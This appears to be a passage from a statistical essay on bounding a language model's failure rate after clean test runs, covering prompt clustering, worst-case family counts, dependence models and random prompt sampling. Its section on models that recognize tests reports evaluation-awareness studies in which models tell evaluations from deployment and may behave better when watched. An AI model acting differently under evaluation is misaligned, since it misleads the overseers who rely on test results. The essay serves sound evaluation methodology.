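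Even for the same model and prompts, the estimate of ρ is uncertain. Li and Ni estimated intraclass correlations as low as −0.06 for some measures of how hard images are to classify, although the true value can't be negative. When no prompt fails, underestimating ρ makes the bound on the failure rate too low, so using the upper confidence limit for ρ is safer than using the estimate itself.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can instead make the estimated design effect too high. *Who Gets Named* compared two groups of prompts and got a design effect of 3.83 when it measured correlation within each group. Pooling the groups raised this to 5.35, because the difference between their averages was then counted as correlation within prompts.

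Taking ρ from an earlier model has a more serious drawback, because developers often train a new version on the failures of the old one. If the old model failed on whole templates and the developer fixed those templates, the remaining failures may be scattered across families or concentrated in one family that nobody noticed. We can't tell which from the old value of ρ, so a report that uses it should give the bound for a range of ρ values.

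Medical researchers have done this for a trial with no adverse events. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) covers 2,424 young children who received 10,249 treatments with a tooth varnish. Staff reached parents after 8,548 of the treatments and found no reactions that the investigators attributed to the varnish. A child who reacts once may well react again, but with no reactions at all, the correlation between reactions in the same child "could not be estimated from the data". The paper instead gives upper bounds of 0.035% for a correlation of 0, 0.092% for 0.5 and 0.148% for 1, so the unknown correlation changes the bound by a factor of about four.

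### The worst case counts families

A tester who has no defensible value for ρ can do without one. If all ten wordings in a family pass, then a wording picked at random from that family also passes. The chance that the family is clean therefore can't exceed the chance that a random wording passes, which is 1 − p. With F independent families,

P(clean run) ≤ (1 − p)^F,

and the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/F). For 52 families, this is 5.6%, the same as for a ρ of 1. It holds for any kind of dependence inside the families, including the contrived pattern above.

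This is the rule-of-three calculation with families in place of prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* made a similar choice for one set of results. Its researchers had kept only the overall rate for 670 answers, not the individual judgments, so they calculated a Wilson interval as if there had been 52 results, one per prompt. For a rate of zero, that would raise the interval's upper bound from 0.57% to 6.9%.

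Families can differ in size, because a clean family counts once whether it has two wordings or 40. Jin and colleagues' 200 hazard queries formed 162 groups at their threshold, so a clean run would give a worst-case bound of 1.8%. Using the estimate of about 82 independent queries from the earlier variance calculation would give 3.6%. A large family adds a lot of variance to an average when some families fail and others pass, but it doesn't reduce what a clean run tells us about the other families.

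The 1.8% is a bound on the family average, however, so the failure rate in use could be higher.

The worst case also depends on how broadly the tester defines a family. Garcia and colleagues' correlation of 1 means that every treatment of the same child has the same outcome. But the children came from 52 preschool centers, two clinics and 26 housing developments. If everyone at one site shared an outcome, there would be at most 80 independent trials, and the bound would be at least 3.7% instead of 0.148%. Assuming a shared outcome would be absurd for allergies, which differ from child to child, but it might be reasonable for a contaminated batch of varnish.

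The bound on the failure rate depends on how the prompts are grouped into families. If 52 requests each use one of four role-play templates, grouping by request gives 52 families and a bound of 5.6%, while grouping by template gives four families and a bound of 53%. The first bound is appropriate only if the model's response depends mainly on the request. It also assumes that the families are independent, which is false if one cause, such as a filter on the whole test, makes them all pass.

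### Putting the effective number into the independent formula

Many testers would take the shortcut of dividing 520 by the design effect and putting the result into the formula for independent prompts. At a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective number of prompts is 520/1.9, or 273.7. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/273.7), or 1.09%.

The beta-binomial bound for the same ρ is 0.82%, so the design-effect shortcut gives a higher limit than necessary. The design effect describes how correlation changes the variance of an average, whereas the probability of a clean run depends on how often a family has no failures. At ρ = 0.1, ten wordings count as 5.3 independent prompts for the variance and 7.0 for a clean run.

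We can check whether the shortcut is cautious in general, without assuming a beta distribution. Let X be the number of failures in a family of m prompts. A standard inequality, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that

P(X > 0) ≥ (EX)² / E(X²),

where E stands for the average over families. If the average number of failures is fixed, they can be confined to a few families only if those families have many failures each, and that makes E(X²) large.

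The average of X is mp. Its variance, from the last section, is mp(1 − p) times the design effect, which we can call d. Adding the square of the mean gives E(X²) = mp(1 − p)d + m²p². Substituting these into the inequality and canceling mp gives

P(X > 0) ≥ mp / ((1 − p)d + mp).

A clean run needs X to be zero in all F families, so its probability is at most [(1 − p)d / ((1 − p)d + mp)]^F. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

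p/(1 − p) = (d/m) × (0.05^(−1/F) − 1).

In the example, the right side is 0.19 × 0.0593, or 0.01127, and the bound on p is 1.11%. This bound holds for any pattern of failures with a ρ of 0.1, provided the families are independent.

When failures are rare, mp is small compared with d, and the limit on the chance of a clean run is close to e^(−Fmp/d). Fm is the number of prompts, so Fm/d is the effective number. The shortcut gives nearly the same expression, so its result is very close to the guaranteed bound.

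| ρ | Beta-binomial | Some families never fail, the rest share one rate | Shortcut | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82% | 0.89% | 1.09% | 1.11% |
| 0.3 | 1.33% | 1.79% | 2.11% | 2.15% |
| 0.5 | 1.96% | 2.88% | 3.12% | 3.16% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The shortcut gives a slightly low bound. A model that fails on two of the ten wordings in some families, and on none in the others, has a ρ of about 0.1 and almost reaches the guaranteed bound. The difference is only 0.02 points, and the guaranteed formula is just as easy to use.

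The shortcut is less safe when the test has very few families, because the bound is then too high for failures to count as rare. With a single clean family of ten prompts and a ρ of 0.5, the shortcut gives a bound of 81%, but the pattern in the third column allows a failure rate of 90%.

Kaur objects that the exact formula requires a whole number of trials. The fraction itself hardly matters, since rounding 273.7 down to 273 changes the bound from 1.089% to 1.091%. The stronger part of the objection is that the formula's guarantee relies on the binomial distribution, and the number of failures in a test with families doesn't follow that distribution for any number of trials. The shortcut therefore lacks the guarantee implied by the phrase "exact 95% bound". The inequality above has that guarantee, but gives a slightly higher bound.

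For tests with clustering, Kaur recommends publishing both the exact interval for the original prompt count and an interval from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations, a regression method for grouped data. When no prompt failed, the regression method fails for the same reason as the clustered standard error, which leaves the beta-binomial model. Kaur's reporting template also includes ρ, either estimated from the run or given as an upper bound, but only the upper bound is possible for a run with no failures. The exact interval should also be labeled, so that a reader who sees 0.57% next to 1.96% knows that the smaller figure assumes 520 independent prompts.

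### Components or finer units

Two results from 2026 show how much the bound depends on what the tester counts. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a program that looks for faults in a simulated decision-making system. They divided the system into 24 components and ran it under three levels of demand. They defined a failure as a stable report of a fault in a component where they had not planted one.

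Only 20 components produced enough data to judge, and none failed. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. Some components had enough data at two or three levels of demand, giving 54 combinations of component and demand level. None of these failed either, and counting them separately gives a bound of 5.4%.

Before the final test, Zhu and Chang chose the component as the unit and set a tolerance of 20%. They based their conclusion on the 13.9% bound and reported the 5.4% bound only as a description. The system passes under either bound. With a tolerance of 10%, it would have passed when counting the 54 prompts but failed when counting components, and a tester free to choose the unit afterward would have been tempted to count prompts.

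The worst case may be too pessimistic, because Zhu and Chang refitted the system for each level of demand, and a component could behave differently each time. If ρ were 0.5 for results from the same component, the beta-binomial bound would be about 8.4%. But they had no failures from which to estimate ρ, so counting components was the sensible choice. They also chose not to count the study's 3,456,000 simulated episodes as independent units. Doing so would have made the bounds far tighter than the evidence allows.

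### One set of prompts, four models

The other result has a larger headline number, 604 cases without a failure. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) built a system to turn written descriptions of machines and processes into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. A language model writes a design, a commercial checking program lists its errors, and the model tries again until the checker finds none. Every case ended with an accepted design. The researchers treated the cases as independent and calculated an upper bound of 0.495% on the failure rate.

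The 604 cases came from only 151 distinct prompts, each given to four language models. A prompt hard for one model may be hard for the others, so the four cases from each prompt form a family. In the worst case, the test has 151 independent trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/151), or 1.96%. The bound would be 0.95% with a ρ of 0.5 between models on the same prompt, and 0.57% with a ρ of 0.1.

LaVoie and colleagues state that their bound applies to cases drawn from the mixture of four models. The correct bound for that mixture is somewhere between 0.495% and 1.96%. But an engineering firm would probably use one model. Each model answered 151 prompts without failing, so its bound is 1.96%, whatever the correlation between models. Pooling the results doesn't lower this bound. If three of the models never failed and the fourth failed 1.96% of the time, the average would be 0.49%, just inside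 the published bound of 0.495%.

Unlike most tests with no final failures, this one provides plenty of evidence about ρ. Only 309 of the 604 first attempts passed the checker, and LaVoie and colleagues have released every attempt, so anyone could use the 295 failures to measure how often the four models had trouble with the same prompts. That correlation might not hold for the final outcomes, since the repair process could fix the shared difficulties, but it would be a better starting point than guessing ρ.

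The result of zero failures also depends on how many repairs the system is allowed to make. The checker had accepted 602 of the 604 designs after four rounds, and the other two needed between five and seven. With a limit of four rounds, the same test would have had two failures.

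## When the whole test may share one cause of success

Counting each family as one trial gave the most cautious bound so far, but it still assumes that the families are independent. A single cause could make them all pass. The prompts may be too easy, the scorer may miss the failure, or the model may recognize the test and behave better than it would with users. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the new ones pass for the same reason.

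Let c be the probability that such a cause is present, in which case the run is clean whatever the failure rate. Otherwise the F families are independent, and

P(clean run) ≤ c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^F.

For the 52 families in the earlier example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.6% when c is zero, 6.0% when c is 1% and 8.4% when c is 4%. When c reaches 5%, there is no bound, because even a model that fails on every prompt in real use would have a clean run at least 5% of the time. This would still be true with 5,000 families. The tester has to judge c from evidence other than the clean run.

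### Easy prompts and blind scorers

An earlier section raised the upper bound on the failure rate by about a third because the scorer caught only 76% of failures. That correction assumes the misses are scattered across the failures. A scorer that reads only the first 200 words of each answer would miss every failure that comes after a long, cautious introduction, so the test could show no failures however often the model failed that way.

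A tester can check whether the scorer misses failures by planting answers that are known to be failures. If the scorer catches 29 out of 29, the rule for independent trials puts its miss rate below 10%, at least for failures like the planted ones. The tester can also run the prompts on an older model known to misbehave. If that model fails, the prompts can elicit the behavior. Neither check helps much if the new model recognizes tests better than the old one did.

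### Models that recognize tests

Recent models often consider that they might be being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

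*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It showed them 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. The paper scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. The models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't show how often a model would raise the matter unprompted. Li and colleagues note that counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognize a test, because a model may recognize one without mentioning it.

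The problem has already affected real assessments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated research jobs at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two of the four could tell evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

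Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behavior.

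A shared cause could bias the test in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it sees that its actions have no consequences, in which case a clean run would be stronger evidence than it looks. But a tester who wants to support a never-fail claim can't assume that.

Suppose that the model recognizes 96% of 520 independent prompts as tests, and that recognition always prevents a failure. Then only about 21 prompts are evidence of how it behaves with users. If it fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13%, compared with 0.57% for the full set. This is a deliberately pessimistic reading of AISI's figure, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave no differently. But the model may also have silently recognized some of the other 4%, in which case even the 13% bound is too low.

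### Two parameters for a run of tests

Software engineers faced a similar problem before language models. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe test results with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters:

- x is the failure rate, the same for every test.
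- λ (lambda) is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure.

These determine the chance q that a success is followed by a failure. A test can fail after a failure, with probability xλ, or after a success, with probability (1 − x)q. The two must add up to x, so q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A clean run of n tests needs one initial success and then n − 1 steps from success to success, which gives

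P(clean run) = (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

If λ = x, a failure doesn't make the next one more likely. The fraction reduces to x, and the formula becomes (1 − x)^n, as it should for independent tests. If λ = 1, the first result determines all the others. The fraction is then zero and the chance of a clean run is 1 − x for any n, so a million passes provide no more evidence than one.

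The table shows the values in between for a system that fails on 1% of tests.

| λ | Chance that 520 tests are all clean |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 94% |
| 1 | 99% |

When failures are rare, a long run of n tests without a failure gives about as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent tests. At a λ of 0.99, 520 tests count as about six.

### Reasoning from the least favorable belief

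You can't estimate λ from a clean run, for the same reason you can't estimate the within-family correlation from one. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case approach described earlier. It considers every prior for x and λ that agrees with the assessor's stated beliefs, and uses the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the target.

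In this case the assessor states a prior for x and expresses doubt about independence with two probabilities: that successive results are positively correlated (λ above x), and that they are negatively correlated (λ below x). The assessor doesn't specify how strong the correlation would be or which failure rates it would go with, so the method assumes the worst case. It assigns the probability of positive correlation to λ = 1 and to failure rates above the target, where a perfectly correlated test would make a bad system look good.

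Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear protection system, which must act when a reactor gets into trouble. The target is at most one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴), a figure from the assessment of the Sizewell B power station in Britain. They compare three assessors with different beta priors. All three priors have an average failure rate of 10⁻⁴, but the chance they give the system of meeting the target before any testing is 60%, 63% or 83%. Each assessor also has a 5% doubt in each direction.

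The table applies their theorem to the three priors. For comparison, the last column shows the second assessor with no doubt about independence.

| Clean tests | Beta(2, 20,000) | Beta(1, 10,000) | Beta(0.1, 1,000) | Beta(1, 10,000), no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 63% | 83% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 76% | 83% | 93% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 65% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 17% | 91% | over 99.9% |
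| 10 million | under 0.1% | 2% | 89% | over 99.9% |

As more tests pass, all three assessors' confidence that the system meets the target rises at first and then falls toward zero. The early passes mainly make it less likely that the system is bad and the tests are independent, because such tests would soon have produced a failure. Once that explanation is nearly ruled out, the remaining ones are that the system is good, or that it is bad and all the tests share one cause of success.

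More clean tests then favor the shared-cause explanation. A system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 easily meets the target, but it would be very unlikely to pass ten million independent tests. As the clean run grows, independent tests can explain it only with smaller and smaller failure rates, and a continuous prior gives those rates less and less probability. Perfect correlation explains a run of any length equally well. After 100,000 clean tests, the second assessor's good-system explanation has a weight of about 0.09, and the shared cause has 0.05. After ten million, the good-system explanation has a weight of 0.001, and the shared cause still has 0.05.

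The third assessor's confidence falls so slowly because their prior puts a lot of probability on extremely small failure rates. The negative doubt, that failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect for any assessor, because alternation would make a long run of successes even less likely than independence would.

### When a few failures help

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests with some failures and to assessors who can say much less about x. The assessor only has to state their confidence that the system meets an engineering goal stricter than the target. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles and a goal 100 times stricter. Confidence that the car meets the target still eventually falls to zero if there are no fatal events, but it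 can eventually approach 100% if there are a few.

If λ is 1, every failure leads to another, so a failure can't be followed by a success. The formula for a run with one isolated failure includes the factor 1 − λ, which is zero when λ is 1. The worst-case prior must therefore use a λ below 1, and with any such λ a bad system must eventually fail again. Further miles without a failure are then once again evidence that the system isn't bad.

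For a language model, one failure among thousands of prompts would likewise show that the prompts can elicit the behavior, that the scorer can detect it and that the model doesn't always suppress it during tests. But one failure in 520 independent prompts still raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to about 0.9%. In the car example, each extra failure requires far more clean miles, especially if the failures are consecutive. If the failures are isolated and the assessor's doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as the initial confidence in the engineering goal, the worst-case confidence is zero no matter how long the test continues.

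### Whether the worst case is too severe

Much of the decline comes from allowing λ to be exactly 1. If the second nuclear assessor could justify capping λ at 0.99, worst-case confidence would still fall to about 37% after a million clean tests, but it would recover to 99.9% after ten million, compared with 2% under the original method. A cap seems reasonable for test recognition if a model fails to recognize some tests. It's harder to defend for a scorer that misses every failure of a certain kind.

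The method also assumes the worst about which systems have correlated tests. But a faulty scorer is presumably as likely to be paired with a good system as with a bad one. If the second assessor spreads the 5% of perfect correlation evenly over the prior, confidence is 87% after 100,000 clean tests and then falls back toward its starting value of 63%. Tests that may be spoiled eventually stop adding information, but they don't become evidence against the system. This is more plausible for easy prompts and faulty scorers. The worst-case assumption suits test recognition better, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test is worse in use.

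The Klotz model also describes prompt families poorly. It links each result to the one before, so the order of the tests matters, whereas prompts in fresh conversations have no meaningful order. It also makes correlation fade with distance. If neighboring results have a correlation of 0.5, the first and tenth have a correlation of 0.002, but in a family of ten paraphrases every pair is equally related. In a clean run, ten results in such a chain count as about 5.5 independent prompts, compared with 2.9 under the beta-binomial model in the last section. A chain better suits an AI agent that carries its memory from one task to the next. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that dependence may reach further back than one test or change over time. These flaws don't affect the worst case, because at a λ of 1 all the results are the same and their order is irrelevant.

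The decline also depends on giving no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. If the assessor gives it a weight of w, as in the earlier discussion of never-fail claims, worst-case confidence in a target b no longer falls to zero. After a very long clean run it approaches

w / (w + (1 − b)φ),

where φ is the doubt about positive correlation. Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system simple enough that an assessor is 70% confident it has no faults. With a φ of 5%, confidence in the target rises to 93% and stops there, because a perfect system and a perfectly correlated test explain the results equally well. If w is only 1%, the limit is 17%.

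They don't extend this argument to self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning and can't be expected to be faultless. The same is true of language models, so anyone testing one mostly can't use the argument either. Without it, even a tiny doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples, with 100,000 tests and no failures, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047% if the tests are certainly independent, but 10% if there is a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated.

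That sensitivity makes the worst case a poor choice for a headline number, since few people could say whether their doubt is 0.1% or 1%. It is more useful for checking a claim that assumes independence. If the claim still holds with a doubt of a few percent, the shared cause can be set aside. If it doesn't, Salako and Zhao advise looking for other evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations, such as a check of the scorer, before running more tests.

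### A set of priors for language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to language models. Like Salako and Zhao, they avoid choosing one prior. Their method, HIP-LLM, lets the prior's parameters vary within stated ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. For example, suppose a model passes all 100 test prompts, and the prior for its failure rate is a beta distribution with a first parameter between 0.5 and 2 and a second parameter of 1. The average failure rate after the test is then between 0.5% and 1.9%.

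HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy, which resembles prompt families much more than a chain does. A domain such as coding contains subdomains such as Python and C++. Each subdomain has its own success rate, and the rates within a domain come from a shared distribution, so results in Python also inform the estimate for C++. The method weights each subdomain and domain by how often people use it. It can estimate either a failure rate or the chance of no failures in the next N tasks.

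Salako and Zhao's worst case covers the dependence between tests, while HIP-LLM's ranges cover only what the assessor believes about the success rates. HIP-LLM treats tasks within a subdomain as independent once the subdomain's rate is known. In the example above, 1,000 clean prompts would narrow the range to between 0.05% and 0.2%, and a longer run would move it closer to zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit the method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and they leave scoring errors for future work.

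HIP-LLM also treats domains as independent of each other. Its argument is that coding and law draw on separate skills, so a failure in one tells us little about the other. That may be right for mistakes caused by a lack of skill, but a model could behave well on both the coding and legal tasks because it recognizes that it is being tested. To include that possibility, HIP-LLM would need another parameter shared by every domain. A test run without failures couldn't measure this parameter, so the answer would depend on the range the assessor chose for it.

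## When prompts must be selected at random

The bounds in the last two sections depend on judgments about how the prompts are related, such as a value for ρ or a division into families. A tester who has a complete list of the prompts that a claim covers can avoid those judgments by using a random number generator to choose which ones to run. If the tester draws each prompt separately at random, the ordinary bound for independent prompts holds for the failure rate over the whole list, even if the list is full of paraphrases.

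### Why the draw is enough

Suppose a bank has N prompts, and the model fails on prompt i with probability qᵢ. The bank's failure rate p is the average of the qᵢ. A prompt picked at random passes with a probability equal to the average of 1 − qᵢ, which is 1 − p. If the tester makes n such picks from the full bank and runs each in a fresh conversation, the results are independent, and

P(clean run) = (1 − p)^n.

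The calculation does not depend on how similar the prompts are. Paraphrases may all pass or fail together, but the random number generator is no more likely to pick a given pair of paraphrases than any other pair of prompts.

Testers usually avoid picking the same prompt twice. The chance of a clean run is then the product of the n prompts' pass probabilities, averaged over all possible samples. This average is at most (1 − p)^n by Maclaurin's inequality, so the ordinary bound still holds.

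Take a bank of 10,000 prompts in 1,000 families of ten, and suppose that K of the prompts always fail. A random sample of 520 misses all K with probability

C(10,000 − K, 520) / C(10,000, 520).

This is 5.3% when K is 55 and just under 5% when K is 56, so the 95% upper bound after a clean run is 55 prompts, or 0.55% of the bank. The formula for independent prompts gives a slightly higher bound, 0.57%, because it doesn't account for the tester having checked 5% of the bank.

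If the tester draws 52 whole families at random, the sample also contains 520 prompts. In the worst case, the model fails on all ten prompts in each bad family. The sample misses every bad family with probability 5.2% if the bank contains 54 of them, and 4.9% if it contains 55, so the bound is 54 families, or 5.4% of the bank. This is slightly lower than the worst-case bound from the earlier section that counts families, because the bank is finite.

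The table shows the chance of a clean run when 50 prompts in the bank always fail.

| Where the 50 bad prompts are | 520 prompts drawn individually | 52 families drawn whole |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 50 families | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| All the prompts in five families | 6.9% | 77% |

Whether the failures are spread out or concentrated in a few families of near-duplicate prompts, drawing prompts individually is equally likely to find one. Drawing families, however, will usually miss the failures if they are concentrated.

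A random sample of 520 prompts includes members of about 414 of the 1,000 families on average. All 520 prompts can count as trials for a claim about the bank. The random draw covers only the choice of prompts from the bank, so for a broader claim about whatever process produced the families, it is appropriate to count only the 414 families as trials. This raises the bound to 0.72%. Even testing all 10,000 prompts without a failure would leave a worst-case bound of 0.30% on new families from the same process.

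### Matching a sample by hand

In 1925 the International Statistical Institute accepted both random sampling and purposive selection, in which an expert picks a sample that resembles the population. In a history of the subject, Brewer describes a steady move over the next two decades toward making random sampling mandatory. Neyman made the most influential argument for it in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). He wanted a method whose intervals would be wrong no more often than stated, "whatever the unknown properties of the population".

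Neyman's main example of purposive selection was a sample from the Italian census of 1921. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had to decide which records to keep before the rest were destroyed. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven characteristics matched those of the whole country. The averages for other characteristics often matched poorly. The distributions matched even less closely, including those of the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

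A tester who picks prompts to match real traffic in topic, length and language can have the same problem. The failure rate may depend on something else, such as whether the user writes in the past tense, and the tester can't match on the failure rate itself because the test is supposed to measure it. Neyman accepted that purposive selection could sometimes give perfect results, but attributed them to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

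### The decision rule

| Situation | Random selection needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers a bank or a log of traffic, and the test covers part of it | Yes | The draw connects the tested prompts to the untested ones |
| Nobody knows which prompts form families | Yes | The bound holds without that knowledge |
| Someone kept or dropped prompts after seeing results | Yes, with a fresh draw | The choice of prompts may have produced the clean run |
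| The test covers the whole bank | No | No prompts are left to make an inference about |
| The aim is to refute a never-fail claim | No | One failure is enough, however the tester found it |
| The reader accepts a stated model of the families | No | The model takes the place of the draw |

The third row covers a common practice. A developer tests an early version of a model on a bank of prompts, removes the prompts it fails, calling them "ambiguous" or "out of scope", and later reports no failures on the rest. The early version had already passed the remaining prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on the original bank. A fresh random draw has to come from the full bank, including the removed prompts.

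If the model's answers vary when a prompt is repeated, even a test of the whole bank needs repeated answers. If the tester runs only part of the bank, random selection supports a bound on the failure rate, but Wright's limit on declaring the entire bank free of failures still applies.

Random selection also can't cover what the bank leaves out. Kaur describes a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, made to satisfy the filters and rate limits of commercial APIs by removing items with highly sensitive keywords and cutting the rest to 300 questions in each of seven categories. A random sample from that subset would support a claim about the subset, but the missing questions may be the most likely to cause a failure. Surveys of animal disease have similar gaps. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* started from a Swedish register of 16,478 sheep herds and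 excluded 1,657 whose size was not on record. Its random sample couldn't detect an infection confined to that tenth of the herds.

For the same reason, no random sample can support the claim that no possible prompt causes a failure. No one has a list of all possible prompts to draw from.

Finally, a random sample doesn't show how often a deliberate attacker could make the model fail. If 55 of the 10,000 prompts in the bank always make the model fail, prompts drawn at random cause a failure about once in 182 tries, but an attacker who has found one of the 55 can cause a failure every time. A claim about attackers therefore needs a test in which skilled people search for failures, because a bound on the average rate applies only to prompts drawn at random.

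### Selection schemes and their weights

Random selection means that every prompt in the bank has a known, though not necessarily equal, chance of entering the test. To estimate the bank's failure rate, the tester weights each prompt the model failed by 1 divided by that prompt's chance of selection, adds up the weights, and divides the total by N, the number of prompts in the bank. The table gives the weights for four common schemes, where G is the number of families and m is the size of the prompt's family.

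| Scheme | What the tester draws | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | n of the N prompts | n/N | N/n |
| Stratified | nₕ of the Nₕ prompts in each stratum h | nₕ/Nₕ | Nₕ/nₕ |
| One per family | g of the G families, then one prompt from each | g/(Gm) | Gm/g |
| Two-stage | g of the G families, then t prompts from each | gt/(Gm) | Gm/(gt) |

When no prompt fails, the estimated failure rate is zero whatever the weights are. The prompts' chances of selection still affect the upper bound on the true rate, because failures could be concentrated among the prompts least likely to be selected.

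A stratum is a part of the bank that the tester samples separately, such as one language or one kind of attack. Suppose 90% of a large log of traffic is in English and the rest is in other languages. If the tester samples 520 prompts in the same proportion, 468 in English and 52 in other languages, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p₁)^468 × (1 − p₂)^52, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in the two strata. By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, this is at most (1 − p)^520, where p is the overall failure rate, so the overall bound is still 0.57%. But the bound for the other languages alone is 5.6%, because only 52 prompts came from them.

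With 260 prompts in each stratum, the bound for the other languages drops to 1.15%. The overall bound rises to 1.03%, because all the failures could be in the English traffic, which is now tested with fewer prompts. The better split depends on whether the report makes a separate claim about the other languages.

Neyman showed that the estimate is most precise when the number of draws from each stratum is proportional to its size times the spread of results within it. Measuring the spread requires a preliminary study, and a wrong value can make the estimate less precise than if the draws were proportional to size alone. If an earlier run had no failures, the measured spread is zero in every stratum, so making the draws proportional to size is the sensible default.

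The Swedish survey, which tested for a strain of *Salmonella*, sampled 237 herds of up to 30 sheep and 237 larger herds, although 80% of the herds it sampled from were small. Eradication costs much more in large herds, and the researchers didn't want to use most of their tests on small ones. They calculated that 315 herds would be enough to detect infection in 1% of herds with 95% confidence, then added 50% in case some farmers didn't respond. If only 315 had responded, split equally between small and large herds, and all the infected herds had been small, the chance of detecting infection at that level would have been about 85%.

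Drawing one prompt per family works well when the families are the same size. In the bank of 1,000 families, testing one prompt from each of 520 families gives about the same bound as testing 520 prompts drawn individually. Drawing by family is also better at finding failures that fill whole families. If the model fails every prompt in five families, this scheme misses all five 2.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% when prompts are drawn individually.

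Testing one prompt per family can mislead when families differ in size. Suppose the bank of 10,000 instead has one family of 1,000 paraphrases and 900 families of ten, and the model fails on every prompt in the large family and no others, for a failure rate of 10%. A tester who draws 520 of the 901 families with equal chances will miss the large family 42% of the time and see no failures. That result is good evidence that the failure rate averaged over families is low, but poor evidence about the rate over all prompts.

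The usual remedy is to draw families with probability proportional to their size. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, describe this for health surveys that first pick villages and then pick people within them. If the survey takes the same number of people from each chosen village, everyone has the same chance of selection, and the results need no weights. With one prompt per draw, and repeats allowed, this is equivalent to drawing prompts individually.

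A tester sampling from traffic also has to check whether the list has one entry per use or one per distinct prompt. If software has removed exact duplicates from a log, a prompt sent 10,000 times is as likely to be selected as one sent once. To make a claim about uses, the tester should draw from the full log or weight each prompt by how often users sent it.

### Dividing a budget between families and prompts

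Veterinary surveys often have to show that a region is free of a disease without testing every animal. Infected animals cluster in certain herds, much as a model's failures cluster in certain prompt families. Planners choose how many herds to sample and how many animals to test in each, so that the survey would probably detect the disease if it were present above a chosen level, called the design prevalence.

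For prompts, let v be the share of families that are vulnerable and w the chance that a random prompt in a vulnerable family fails. Testing t prompts in a vulnerable family produces at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − w)^t. A randomly drawn family is therefore both vulnerable and detected with probability v × [1 − (1 − w)^t], and g families reveal at least one failure with probability

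1 − (1 − v × [1 − (1 − w)^t])^g.

The table gives the number of families needed for 95% detection when 1% of families are vulnerable and half the prompts in them fail. The last column assumes that the scorer catches only 76% of failures, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's check, so w falls from 0.5 to 0.38.

| Prompts per family | Families | Total prompts | Families with a 76% scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
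| 1 | 598 | 598 | 787 |
| 2 | 398 | 796 | 486 |
| 3 | 341 | 1,023 | 392 |
| 5 | 308 | 1,540 | 329 |
| 10 | 299 | 2,990 | 301 |

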